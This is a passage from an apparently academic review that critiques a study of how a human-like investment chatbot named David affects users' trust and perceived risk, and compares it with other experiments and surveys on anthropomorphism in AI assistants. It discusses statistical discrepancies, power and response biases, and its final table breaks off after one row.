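Among people who rate their own knowledge at 1, each additional point of PA is associated with 0.28 points more cognitive trust. At the top rating of 7, the increase is about half that, 0.14 points, and the indirect effect on perceived risk is still roughly −0.05. The link between PA and trust would reach zero only at a rating of about 13 (0.303 ÷ 0.023), which is beyond the end of the scale.

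The equation also has only one coefficient for cognitive trust, so it assumes that an extra point of trust lowers perceived risk equally for experts and novices. Experts may be less reassured by an adviser's competence, perhaps because they know that good advisers also lose money, but the published model could not detect this difference.

Participants who rated their own knowledge higher found the adviser more human-like (a correlation of 0.26) and placed more affective trust (0.33) and slightly more cognitive trust (0.11) in it. This doesn't suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable are more sceptical either. Under the three-factor theory, we would expect people who understand the advice to find the adviser less human-like. Some of these correlations may simply come from people who tick high numbers on every scale.

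Participants who rated their own knowledge higher also perceived more risk, as the researchers had predicted. But Holzmeister and colleagues asked 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries to rate the risk in the same charts of returns, and found negligible differences between the two groups. In both groups, the chance of losing money was the best predictor of perceived risk. That survey had no adviser, so it didn't test how professionals react to David. Still, if finance professionals and laypeople see about as much risk in the same numbers, the higher ratings in the chatbot experiment may reflect confidence, education or an interest in investing rather than expertise.

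### Is the difference in the direct effect real?

The change of sign depends mainly on the direct effect growing with knowledge. The test for this is the interaction between perceived anthropomorphism and knowledge, which Reani and colleagues report in several versions of their analysis, including structural equation models, which estimate the equations for trust and risk together. Finding a significant slope at high knowledge and a non-significant one at low knowledge is not enough, because the two confidence intervals overlap.

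| Version of the analysis | Interaction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.032 | 0.05 or higher |
| Regression with centred variables | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Structural equation model, as described in the text | 0.243 | 0.049 |
| Structural equation model, as shown in the table of results | 0.218 | 0.084 |
| Standardised path model with centred variables | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| Regression with two further interactions | 0.024 | 0.202 |

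Some of these estimates are on different scales, so their sizes are not comparable, but all six are positive. That is mild evidence for a real difference, though the six analyses are not independent because they use the same 1,256 people. Some p-values are below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and others are above it, so a reader's conclusion could depend on which analysis she saw.

In the version with two further interactions, the slope between human-likeness and risk can also vary with trust. It seemed flatter among people with more cognitive trust (p = 0.062) and steeper among people with more affective trust (p = 0.060), although both results just missed significance. The interaction with knowledge is weakest in this version, so part of the apparent effect of knowledge may be due to trust.

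The check that used centred scores is also puzzling. Centring means subtracting the average from each score before multiplying, and by itself it cannot change the coefficient of the interaction or of cognitive trust. Yet the interaction coefficient went from 0.032 to 0.073, and the cognitive trust coefficient from −0.354 to −0.230. The refitted regression must differ from the main one in some other way, perhaps in its scaling or control variables.

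The researchers' listed hypotheses also did not include a growing direct effect. They predicted that knowledge would raise perceived risk in general and change the links between human-likeness and the two forms of trust. The experiment's firmest result about knowledge is the predicted weakening of the cognitive-trust link (p = 0.0086), and the confidence interval for the resulting change in the indirect effect excludes zero. The growing direct effect, which would produce a reversal, is less certain.

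### Where the abstract and the tables disagree

Reani and colleagues write in the abstract that participants with high financial knowledge "exhibit a positive direct and indirect effect". The direct effect is positive, but the published indirect effect through cognitive trust is −0.060 at high knowledge, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Anyone who relied on the abstract would believe that trust makes knowledgeable users see *more* risk.

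The mistake may come from the index of moderated mediation, which measures how much the indirect effect changes with each extra point of knowledge. Here the index is +0.0096, which means that a negative effect becomes less negative as knowledge increases, but it is easy to misread as a positive effect. The affective route doesn't support the abstract's claim either, because its effect is just as positive for less knowledgeable participants as for knowledgeable ones, whereas the abstract presents a contrast between them.

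The abstract also states that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both cognitive and affective trust, but the results support this only for cognitive trust. Perceived anthropomorphism was associated with more trust of both kinds, and more closely with affective trust (a coefficient of 0.401, against 0.218 for cognitive trust). However, only cognitive trust was associated with lower perceived risk. People with more affective trust saw slightly more risk (0.105, p = 0.048), and that association was no longer significant after the researchers added knowledge to the equation. They acknowledge this in their discussion and suggest that warmth without competence may not make people feel safe when the stakes are high.

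The structural equation model has a similar problem. After the results table, the researchers list affective trust, perceived anthropomorphism and self-rated knowledge as each having a significant positive effect on perceived risk. But the p-values in the table are 0.139, 0.807 and 0.894, and the last two coefficients are slightly negative. The coefficients in the text also differ from those in the table. The researchers mention a version of the model without control variables, which could explain the different coefficients but not the claims in the list.

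These discrepancies do not affect the raw correlations or the main regression. But summaries of the paper should not repeat the abstract's phrase "positive indirect effect", because the tables contradict it and it sounds like the strongest evidence for a reversal.

### Did David change anyone's mind?

The researchers don't report whether people who met David perceived less risk than people who met bot#156, although they had the data to compare them. That comparison would have most directly answered whether a human-like design makes advice seem less risky. They did compare trust across all eight designs, and found no significant difference in cognitive trust (p = 0.604) or affective trust (p = 0.275). No single cue or combination of cues significantly affected trust either.

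Reani and colleagues explain the trust result by saying that the cues mainly change how human the adviser seems, and affect trust only through that impression. But an indirect effect would still produce a difference between the groups. If David seems more human, and seeming more human raises trust, people who met David should trust their adviser more on average.

The difference would be small, though. The complete David scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the complete bot. If each of those points really caused 0.218 points of cognitive trust, the gain would be:

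0.57 × 0.218 ≈ 0.12 points

With about 157 people in each group and answers that vary this much, two groups would typically differ by about 0.10 points by chance. The comparison would detect a true gain of 0.12 points only about one time in four. Even with more than a thousand participants, the manipulation was too weak to test the chain from design to trust, so the null result does not refute it.

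The same reasoning applies to perceived risk, but comparing it between the two manners of speaking would still be useful. About 628 people heard each one, which gave the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference in perceived risk. If they had tested for a difference and found none, they could have ruled out a large effect of friendly speech.

Without such comparisons, a hidden common cause could still explain the correlations. The causation could also run in the other direction, because someone who already thinks the recommended fund is safe may conclude that the adviser is competent.

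*Estimating the causal effect of measured endogenous variables* (2020) proposes solving this problem by using random assignment as an *instrument*. The researcher estimates how much the assigned design changes the outcome and divides this by how much it changes the impression. Suppose friendly speech raised perceived risk by 0.03 points. Since it raised human-likeness by 0.29 points, the estimated effect would be 0.03 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.10 points of risk per point of human-likeness. Participants' personalities would not distort this estimate, because the friendly version was randomly assigned.

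The method has two requirements that would be hard to meet in this experiment. First, friendly speech must affect perceived risk only by making the adviser seem human, which is false if small talk also makes him seem unprofessional. Second, the design must have a strong effect on how human he seems. A common rule of thumb is that the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, should be at least 10. It was 2.89 for the eight designs. For manner of speaking alone it is about 9.9, so analysing that cue would be the most promising.

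### The case for studying impressions

Reani and colleagues give three reasons for choosing perceived anthropomorphism as their main predictor. First, two people can experience the same interface differently, and trust should depend on that experience. Second, measuring the experience also captures differences in people's tendency to anthropomorphise and in their history with chatbots. Third, companies rarely copy the exact combination of cues in an experiment, so a finding about human-likeness in general should be more useful to them than one about a particular photo and name.

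The first reason is a good one. Phillips and de Visser likewise describe anthropomorphism as a probable step between a robot's design and people's responses to it, and expect its effects to vary with the person and the task. But they distinguish evidence about design features, which can guide designers, from evidence about the qualities people ascribe to a robot, which helps to interpret the consequences of a design.

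The second reason is also the main weakness of the approach. The measure captures people's tendency to anthropomorphise, which may also be a hidden cause of high trust. The third reason, that findings about impressions carry over to other systems, holds only if an impression has the same effects however it arises. David might score a point higher on human-likeness because of a clear explanation or a joke about the weather, and there is little reason to expect the two to affect perceived risk equally.

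The researchers are much more cautious near the end of their paper than in the abstract. They say their analysis does not establish a causal order among human-likeness, trust and perceived risk, and that stronger claims would require experiments that manipulate trust or follow people over time. Yet they write that anthropomorphism "actually shapes risk perception via trust", and they recommend adapting an adviser's warmth to the user's expertise.

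They also concede that the trust ratings may partly reflect participants' earlier experience with AI. They add that random assignment should spread this experience evenly across the designs, so that it doesn't bias comparisons between them. That is correct, but their main results are not comparisons between designs, and even with random assignment, experienced chatbot users could give higher ratings for both human-likeness and trust. They suggest that future studies include a short questionnaire about trust in AI before the chat, which would help with this problem.

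The researchers also caution that their results come from one investment scenario and may not hold for medical advice. Because participants rated their own knowledge, the researchers suggest comparing finance professionals with lay participants. If professionals reacted to David as the participants with high self-ratings did, it would be much easier to attribute the pattern to knowledge.

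## Other experiments that vary how human-like an assistant seems

Reani and colleagues did not report whether people who met David saw less risk than people who met bot#156. Other researchers have made such comparisons by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in voice, manner, appearance or description. Three of the experiments below used perceived risk as an outcome, and the others measured trust or how readily people followed the assistant.

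The expectation that human-like cues raise trust comes partly from research on cars and robots. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) cites a 2014 experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. It also cites a 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch as evidence that people tend to trust human-like robots more. These results may not hold for advisers, because people who work with a robot can usually see whether it does its job, while an investor may wait years to learn whether advice was good.

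Reani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on investment advice, in which Morana and colleagues varied a chatbot's name, picture and language, and users trusted the more human-like versions more. The experiment looked at how likely people were to follow the recommendation and did not directly test whether the design changed perceived risk.

### A voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* reports the largest experiment with a risk question. In it, 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone received the same answers, but about half also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Separately, each answer began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky an error would be.

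The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate. Based on the published coefficients, a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate" about 38% of the time with the voice and 33% without it. The published standard error for this effect (0.004) looks too small. Participants differed so much that it should be at least 0.03, which would still leave the effect significant, but by a much smaller margin.

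Neither the voice nor the word "I" changed perceived risk overall. A typical participant would rate about half of all answers "somewhat" or "extremely" risky to get wrong. The data are compatible with the voice having any effect on that share from a decrease of about four percentage points to an increase of about one. This result is more informative than the null results on trust in the David experiment because it rules out a large effect on perceived risk.

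The word "I" made a difference on two of the five topics, in opposite directions. The figures below are also calculated from the published coefficients.

| Topic | Answers rated "somewhat" or "extremely" risky to get wrong, with "the system" | The same, with "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 64% | 62% |
| Careers | 44% | 46% |

These differences are statistically significant but tiny. The share varied far more by topic, from about 27% for travel to 63% for medication. The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication, and that it may have made career advice sound more subjective. The word did not make the system seem more human-like overall, so the effects, if real, probably have little to do with people seeing the system as human-like.

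The wording of the question limits what these ratings can show. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, participants imagined relying on each answer and rated how risky a mistake in it would be. They therefore had to assume an error and judge its consequences. The risk of acting on advice also depends on how likely an error is:

risk of acting on the advice = chance that it is wrong × harm if it is wrong

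Suppose a user thinks an answer about a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong and rates the harm from an error at 8 out of 10. The expected harm is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. If a pleasant voice lowers her estimate of the chance of error to 5%, the expected harm falls to 0.4, but her answer to the experiment's question is still 8. The voice did raise perceived accuracy, so it may have made the answers seem safer to act on without changing the harm ratings.

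Reani and colleagues cite this experiment as showing "a clear effect of anthropomorphism on risk perception". They describe a chain in which a human-like system seems more accurate and therefore less risky, but the experiment did not test that chain. It found no overall effect on risk ratings and two very small effects in opposite directions. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract of *Believing Anthropomorphism* mentions the lower risk ratings in one context but not the higher ones for careers.

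*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* used the same two cues to compare age groups. Members of Generation Z found the system less human-like and trusted it less than older people did. The study found no sign that the cues affected the generations differently.

### A warm manner

In an online shopping experiment, Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang assigned 320 people to a chatbot that was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent (*Rethinking Conversation Styles of Chatbots from the Customer Perspective*, 2025). People saw less risk with the warm chatbot, but competence had no significant effect on perceived risk. Competence did make them more willing to accept the chatbot, but acceptance did not explain the effect of warmth on risk.

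David's users showed nearly the opposite pattern. They perceived less risk when they thought the adviser was competent, but not when they felt it cared about them. The shopping result fits the affect heuristic better, since customers may have felt safer simply because they liked the chatbot's manner.

However, the comparison was between a warm shop assistant and a cold one, so the result could mean that coldness raises perceived risk rather than that extra friendliness lowers it. Warmth may also matter more in shopping than in investing. A customer worried about getting a refund has some reason to care whether the seller is friendly, but a friendly adviser cannot stop a fund from losing money.

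An experiment on trust gives some support to the idea that coldness is what makes an assistant's advice seem riskier. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of 21, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 model about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Trust rose by 0.54 points out of 7 when the chatbot's warmth went from minimal to medium, but by only about 0.06 more from medium to maximal. If perceived risk follows the same pattern, a company would gain something by making a curt assistant polite, but very little more by making it effusive.

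Kadambi and colleagues instructed the model to show different levels of warmth and competence to 58 participants, and different levels of two kinds of empathy to the other 57. They did not vary human-likeness directly. The table gives the change in ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between the minimal and maximal level of each trait.

| Trait | Perceived human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
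| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's point of view) | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but a model told to be less competent will probably give answers that are worse, not just worded differently, and it is sensible for users to trust them less. The warmth result is closer to the question about David, but the model wrote new replies for each participant, so the content of its answers may have varied along with its tone.

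The advice varied less between conditions in Su's student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*. In it, 227 people read an exchange between a chatbot and a woman called Anna, who had either received a security alert about her online account or noticed changes in how many bus passengers wore masks. The precise chatbot gave her a short numbered list of steps. The supportive one gave much the same steps but added sympathy, questions about her worries and an offer of further help.

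The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points out of 7. It also seemed to lower cognitive trust by 0.26 points, although that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). This trade-off could matter because people with more cognitive trust were more willing to follow the advice in both high-risk and low-risk scenarios. People with more affective trust were more willing to follow it only in the low-risk scenarios.

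Su's experiment can't show whether a supportive manner makes advice seem less risky, because the risk was part of the scenario. The risk questions were about Anna's situation, such as the danger of someone breaking into her account, rather than the danger of following the chatbot's advice. The scenarios and styles also differed in unintended ways. Anna was a student in the low-risk versions and in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk ones, and the supportive replies were several times as long as the precise ones.

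### A human-like face

Aubel, Pikturniene and Joye (2022) tested financial risk more directly in *Risk Perception and Risk Behavior in Response to Service Robot Anthropomorphism*. They asked 293 people to imagine choosing an investment with the help of a robot in a bank. Each participant saw a picture of either a machine-like robot (Ethon 2), a somewhat human-like one (Pepper), a robot with a realistic human face (Erica) or a real person presented as a robot.

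Participants then rated four kinds of risk. Functional risk, which includes worries about whether the bank's services would be reliable, is the closest to the risk of bad advice. Privacy risk concerns giving the bank personal information. The other two are psychological risk, such as worrying while using the service, and the risk of wasting time. The table shows the average ratings, which are on a scale from 1 to 7 except in the last row.

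| Measure | Ethon 2 | Pepper | Erica | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness | 1.90 | 2.63 | 2.68 | 4.97 |
| Uncanniness | 3.86 | 3.58 | 4.35 | 3.76 |
| Functional risk | 3.85 | 3.87 | 4.26 | 3.89 |
| Privacy risk | 3.66 | 3.10 | 3.88 | 3.64 |
| Investment choices (1 = cautious, 6 = risky) | 2.53 | 2.44 | 2.68 | 2.54 |

Privacy risk differed significantly across the four pictures, but the other three kinds of risk, including functional risk, did not. Privacy risk fell from Ethon 2 to Pepper, rose for Erica and fell slightly for the real person, as the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts. But the last drop could easily be due to chance, and even the overall difference would not be significant after a strict correction for testing four kinds of risk.

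Participants in this experiment found Erica and Pepper about equally human-like, so human-likeness cannot explain why Erica seemed riskier for their privacy. Reani and colleagues describe the result as greater perceived risk when anthropomorphism is high, but that matches only the labels the researchers gave the robots. Eeriness is a better candidate, since participants found Erica clearly eerier than Pepper, and in the statistical analysis eeriness linked Erica to higher ratings on all four kinds of risk. However, eeriness was measured rather than assigned, so people who are generally nervous about robots could have rated both eeriness and risk highly.

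The pictures had no detectable effect on how participants invested. Participants made six investment choices, for example between a certain return of 2.5% and a 25% chance of a 10% return. Both options pay the same on average, so the choice shows how much risk a person wants to take. The robot did not recommend either option, so this part of the experiment did not test whether people follow a human-like adviser.

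Aubel and colleagues also looked for differences between users. People who were comfortable with new technology expected to lose more time with Erica than with the other three, while people who were less comfortable rated all four similarly. This hints that the effect depends on comfort with technology, but the researchers examined two personal traits and five outcomes, so one or two such patterns could be chance. Being comfortable with technology is also different from knowing about investments.

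### Describing a system as human-like

Companies can also make a system seem human-like by how they describe it. Inie, Druga and colleagues showed people eight pairs of fictitious products, each pair with one human-like description and one plain one, and asked which product they would trust more. When participants chose for themselves, they picked the human-like description 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

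One exception to the average involved a pair of recommender systems, one of which, IntelliTrade, dealt with finances. By the published counts, 42% of participants chose IntelliTrade when it had the human-like description and its rival had the plain one, but only 30% chose it when the descriptions were swapped. Participants showed a similar preference for human-like wording in personal assistants. A particular type of wording is unlikely to have been responsible, because the researchers changed the type between their two rounds of data collection and the preference appeared in both, though it was weaker for the recommender systems in the second.

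When choosing between two legal products, Judy and JurisDecide, participants showed no clear preference for a plain or human-like description. They chose Judy 50% of the time when its description was plain and 47% when it was human-like, a difference small enough to be chance. The published analysis reports a preference for the plain Judy and the human-like JurisDecide, but this is probably an artefact of unequal group sizes. More people saw that pairing (346) than the reverse (274), so those two versions collected more votes. Participants also showed no significant preference for either type of description with the two online health diagnosis products.

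A drawback of a forced choice is that someone can pick a product without trusting it. Several participants said they disliked both options and chose the one that could do less damage. The researchers also asked participants how much they knew about computers, and found that this made no significant difference to whether they preferred human-like or plain wording. This is some evidence against the idea that people with technical knowledge react differently.

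Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used short videos instead of product descriptions. They randomly assigned 470 people without specialist knowledge of AI to watch a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video made the models seem more human-like (2.62 out of 7, against 2.15 in the other groups) and made people more inclined to attribute thoughts and feelings to them.

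The companion video made the models seem most human-like, but it did not increase trust. People who had watched it rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who had watched the tool video. The other two groups fell in between, so the tool video may have raised trust, the companion video may have lowered it, or both.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new group of people and gave them eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious model called Theta, half of which were wrong. The companion video had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after watching it and 76% without a video. The machine video did reduce agreement with answers that contradicted themselves, to 57% compared with 62% across all groups. Presenting a model as a machine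 may therefore make people more alert to visible errors.

### Why the results disagree

The next table brings together the cues that come closest to a change in presentation. A dash means that there is no comparable result.

| Cue | Perceived human-likeness | Trust or perceived accuracy | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice added to text (*Believing Anthropomorphism*) | Higher | Accuracy higher; overall trust unchanged | No overall effect |
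| "I" instead of "the system" (*Believing Anthropomorphism*) | No effect | Accuracy higher for medication, lower for careers | Slightly lower for medication, slightly higher for careers |
| Warm instead of cold chatbot (Xiao and colleagues) | – | – | Lower |
| Warmer chatbot (Kadambi and colleagues) | Higher | Higher, mostly up to medium warmth | – |
| Supportive instead of precise style (Su) | – | Affective trust higher; cognitive trust possibly lower | – |
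| Erica instead of Pepper (Aubel and colleagues) | No difference | – | Higher for privacy; no clear difference for reliability |
| Human-like product description (Inie and colleagues) | – | No overall effect; higher for two pairs of products | – |
| Companion video instead of tool video (Chen and colleagues) | Higher | Lower | – |

The studies disagree partly because they used different types of cue. A voice, a kind remark and a realistic face can all be human-like, but they give users different reasons to feel safe or uneasy. How human-like a system seems is a poor guide to how much people trust it or how risky they find it. The companion video increased human-likeness but was associated with less trust than the tool video, while Erica seemed riskier than Pepper without seeming more human. The topic of conversation can also change how human-like a system seems without much change in trust.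 Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot with varying warmth and competence seemed more human-like when it discussed relationships or healthy living (4.09 out of 7) than biology or history (3.32), but people trusted it about equally on both pairs of topics. These results count against Reani and colleagues' expectation that findings about perceived human-likeness will carry over from one system to another.

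The risk questions were also about different things. David's users rated an investment, Aubel and colleagues' participants rated a bank, and the participants in *Believing Anthropomorphism* rated the consequences of an error. A friendly manner could make a bank seem more trustworthy without making its funds seem safer, and could make an error seem less likely without making it seem less harmful. The results can therefore all be correct even though they appear to conflict.

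The stakes may explain why warmth lowered perceived risk in a shop but affective trust did not lower it for investors. Su's results fit this explanation, because liking the chatbot was associated with following its advice only when Anna was in less danger. The results for "I" fit less well, because participants considered errors about health almost as risky as errors about medication, yet "I" changed the risk ratings only for medication. Shopping and investing also differ in much more than the amount at stake. A better test would give people the same warm or cold adviser for an investment of either $50 or $50,000, and ask separately how likely the advice is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do.

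## Surveys and correlations between seeing an assistant as human-like and trusting it

Most experiments expose people to an unfamiliar assistant for a few minutes, while surveys can ask about one they already use at home. Surveys often find that people who see their assistant as human-like trust it more or worry about it less. The pattern is less clear in experiments that assign human-like cues.

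### Voice assistants and worries about privacy

Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his team surveyed 277 users of voice assistants (KU News, *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, 2026). Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was not directly linked to lower perceived risk.

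The result fits the affect heuristic. Chen argues that users can't easily assess the technology inside the device, so they judge the device by how it makes them feel. He also describes the relationship as quadratic, with perceived risk falling faster as comfort increases.

Chen says a friendly voice makes people forget about the security risk. The survey is compatible with that, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who never worried about privacy may find it easier to enjoy a device that listens in their kitchen. The survey also covered only users, so it probably missed people who found a talking speaker creepy and returned it.

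Security risk is also different from the risk of following advice. If a user asks a smart speaker how many painkillers she can safely take, the security risk is that someone records or steals her question, and the advice risk is that the answer is wrong. An assistant can keep her question private and still recommend a dangerous dose. An enjoyable voice might make both risks seem lower, but the reported results cover only security risk.

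The same limit applies to *A study on innovation resistance of artificial intelligence voice assistants* (Liu, Cheon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 419 people in China about privacy. Users who found their assistant more human-like saw slightly less risk in using it (a correlation of −0.14). The link between worrying about privacy and seeing the assistant as risky was also weaker among these users. Each extra point of worry went with 0.51 points more perceived risk among people whose rating of the assistant's human-likeness was one standard deviation below the mean, and 0.13 points more among those one standard deviation above it.

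The published coefficients imply something that the researchers don't mention:

change in perceived risk per point of human-likeness = 0.312 − 0.119 × privacy worry

Human-likeness went with lower perceived risk among people whose worry was above about 2.6 out of 7, and with higher perceived risk among people who worried less.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The human-likeness scale measured how social, personal, friendly and likeable the assistant seemed, so the survey may only show that people who like their assistant worry less about it. Chen's team did at least measure enjoyment separately. Liu and colleagues also describe their risk scale as running from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement. If that description is correct and they didn't reverse the scores before the analysis, a higher score would mean *less* perceived risk and the results would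 mean the opposite.

### Attributed intelligence and attributed consciousness

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) compared people's impressions of ChatGPT with how they used its advice. The 410 participants were American adults recruited to match the population in age and gender. Each answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, then saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their answer.

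The advice really came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its quality. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched 58% of the time, and overall their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and then its capacity for 20 mental states. Ten of these were about *intelligence*, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten were about *experience*, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43% of participants chose the lowest rating.

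| What participants attributed to ChatGPT | Trust in its advice in general | Trust in its advice on this task | Switching to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | – | – | Positive |
| Experience | – | – | Negative |
| Consciousness | Positive (0.25) | Weakly positive (0.11) | Weakly negative (−0.10) |

Among people who attributed little or no experience to ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 20 points higher switched to its answer roughly 6 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to it tended to switch less often, but this link was less certain.

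The weak negative correlation between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and following its advice could be due to chance. The p-value is just under 0.05, and it is less convincing because the researchers extended the study after the first 200 people gave inconclusive results. Their Bayesian analysis did find strong evidence against a *positive* correlation. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were more likely to say they trusted it, but no more likely to follow its advice.

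Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts about populations. They expect emotions could matter more for advice on relationships or mental health. They didn't ask about perceived risk. Everyone received advice from the same "ChatGPT", so the study can't show what a more human-like design would do.

### Why "human-like" is not one variable

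Two users could both give ChatGPT a middling score for human-likeness, one because it seems to reason and the other because it seems to have feelings. Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest that the first would follow its advice more and the second less. A scale that adds the two impressions could therefore show no relationship with advice-taking even if each is related to it. The researchers suggest this may explain their result on consciousness, because consciousness ratings correlated positively with ratings of both experience and intelligence.

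Kadambi and colleagues found a similar split. Competence raised users' trust in the chatbot but did not make it seem more human-like. It did make users see the chatbot as more similar to themselves, by 0.77 points out of 7, so seeing a chatbot as human-like is different from seeing it as similar to oneself.

The surveys and experiments therefore measure different things as human-likeness. Participants in the David experiment judged whether the adviser seemed natural or fake, Liu and colleagues asked whether an assistant seemed likeable, and Colombatto and colleagues asked about specific mental states. A finding on one of these scales may not hold on another.

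### Why impressions predict trust when assigned cues do not

In the David experiment, seeing the assistant as more human-like correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust, although the assigned designs produced no detectable difference in either kind of trust. Similarly, the voice in *Believing Anthropomorphism* made the system seem more human-like but left overall trust unchanged.

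In the experiment where Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the videos about machines, tools and companions, participants who attributed more cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, to language models agreed more often with the fictitious model Theta. The companion video increased such attributions but didn't detectably increase agreement.

This may be less of a contradiction than it seems. In the first experiment, the companion video raised participants' ratings of the AI's cognitive capacities by about half a point out of 7. If the correlation were entirely causal, that would raise agreement with Theta by only about 1.6 percentage points, from 75.8% to 77.4%. Each group's estimate was uncertain by about five points either way, so the experiment would probably have missed such a small effect.

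Still, impressions and trust can be correlated even when human-likeness has no effect on trust. One reason is that people differ in their lasting tendency to anthropomorphise, which *Who Sees Human?* links to trust and to the responsibility and moral concern that people extend to an agent. Someone with a strong tendency might find both David and bot#156 fairly human-like and trust both. Random assignment puts about the same number of such people in each group, so they create a correlation within the groups but no difference between them.

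In Colombatto and colleagues' study, frequent users of social AI such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and followed its advice less. Some of the negative correlation between attributing consciousness and following advice may therefore come from whatever leads people to use these apps.

Trust could also make an assistant seem more human-like. A user who gets several good answers may start to feel that the assistant understands her, and so rate it as more human-like. Chen and colleagues found a hint that poor answers have the opposite effect. People who had watched the companion video attributed fewer cognitive capacities to language models if they worked through Theta's answers, many of which were wrong or self-contradictory, before giving their ratings (5.41 out of 7, against 5.83). But the drop was not significant across all the groups together, and in Colombatto and colleagues'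 study the accuracy of the advice had no detectable relation to how intelligent ChatGPT seemed.

Kadambi and colleagues' results are better evidence against this explanation. Competence greatly increased trust without noticeably increasing how human the system seemed. If trust generally made a system seem human, both should have risen noticeably.

### The same questionnaire and a taste for high numbers

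Another problem is that the ratings usually come from the same person, on the same form, within a few minutes. *Correlations among workplace bullying, work stress, and social support*, a review of research on employees, warns that shared response tendencies can inflate correlations between such ratings. For example, a participant in a good mood may rate David generously on everything.

Colombatto and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since attributed consciousness went with higher trust ratings but not with more switching. The questionnaire can't explain every correlation, though, because ratings of intelligence did predict switching. People may also sincerely trust a system they think is conscious, but not on questions about countries' populations.

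A simpler habit is choosing high numbers whatever the question. The table shows eight imaginary people who rate an adviser's human-likeness and then their trust in it. Their real opinions on the two are unrelated, but four people add a point to every answer and the other four subtract one.

| Real opinions | Answers of someone who adds a point | Answers of someone who subtracts a point |
|---|---|---|
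| 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 |

The real opinions are uncorrelated, but the eight pairs of answers have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that human-likeness increases trust.

*Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* describes a closely related bias, the habit of agreeing with statements. This habit inflates correlations between scales with positively worded questions and shrinks those between scales with reversed ones. This suggests asking half the trust questions in reverse, for example whether the adviser seems unreliable. Someone who adds a point to every answer will then overstate her trust on one half and understate it on the other, so the errors cancel out.

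The habit of choosing high numbers could fully explain the David result, in which people who found the adviser human-like tended slightly to see more risk. In the example, the habit accounts for half of the variation in each scale and produces a correlation of 0.5. If it accounted for only a tenth, it would produce a correlation of 0.10, the size of the correlation that Reani and colleagues found between perceived anthropomorphism and perceived risk.

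The same habit is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.59 with affective trust, because a habit that strong should also have raised the other correlations, and cognitive trust and perceived risk were negatively correlated (−0.12). Some preference for high numbers would have hidden part of that negative link, so cognitive trust may go with lower perceived risk more strongly than −0.12 indicates.

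### Impressions as the dose a user receives

Reani and colleagues defend studying impressions on the grounds that perceived anthropomorphism measures the "effective dose" that a participant receives. In a drug trial, patients who take the same tablet absorb different amounts, and the amount in their blood may predict their recovery better than the number of tablets they took. By the same logic, David's photo can't affect a user who barely notices it.

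The reply is right that a weak design can hide a real effect. But the amount of a drug in a patient's blood also depends on her kidneys, which affect her health in other ways. Also, a participant who met bot#156 could still rate it 5 out of 7 for human-likeness, whereas a patient who took no tablet has none of the drug in her blood. Most of the "dose" came from something other than the designs, since they explained so little of the variation in these ratings.

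To separate these explanations, researchers could measure people's tendency to anthropomorphise some weeks before an experiment, then randomly and independently vary how human-like the adviser seems and how good its advice is. They would ask about trust and perceived risk, with some questions reverse-worded, and record whether people follow the advice. Several of the explanations could be partly true at once.

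| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness itself changes trust | People trust the human-like version more, and the gap grows with the difference in perceived human-likeness |
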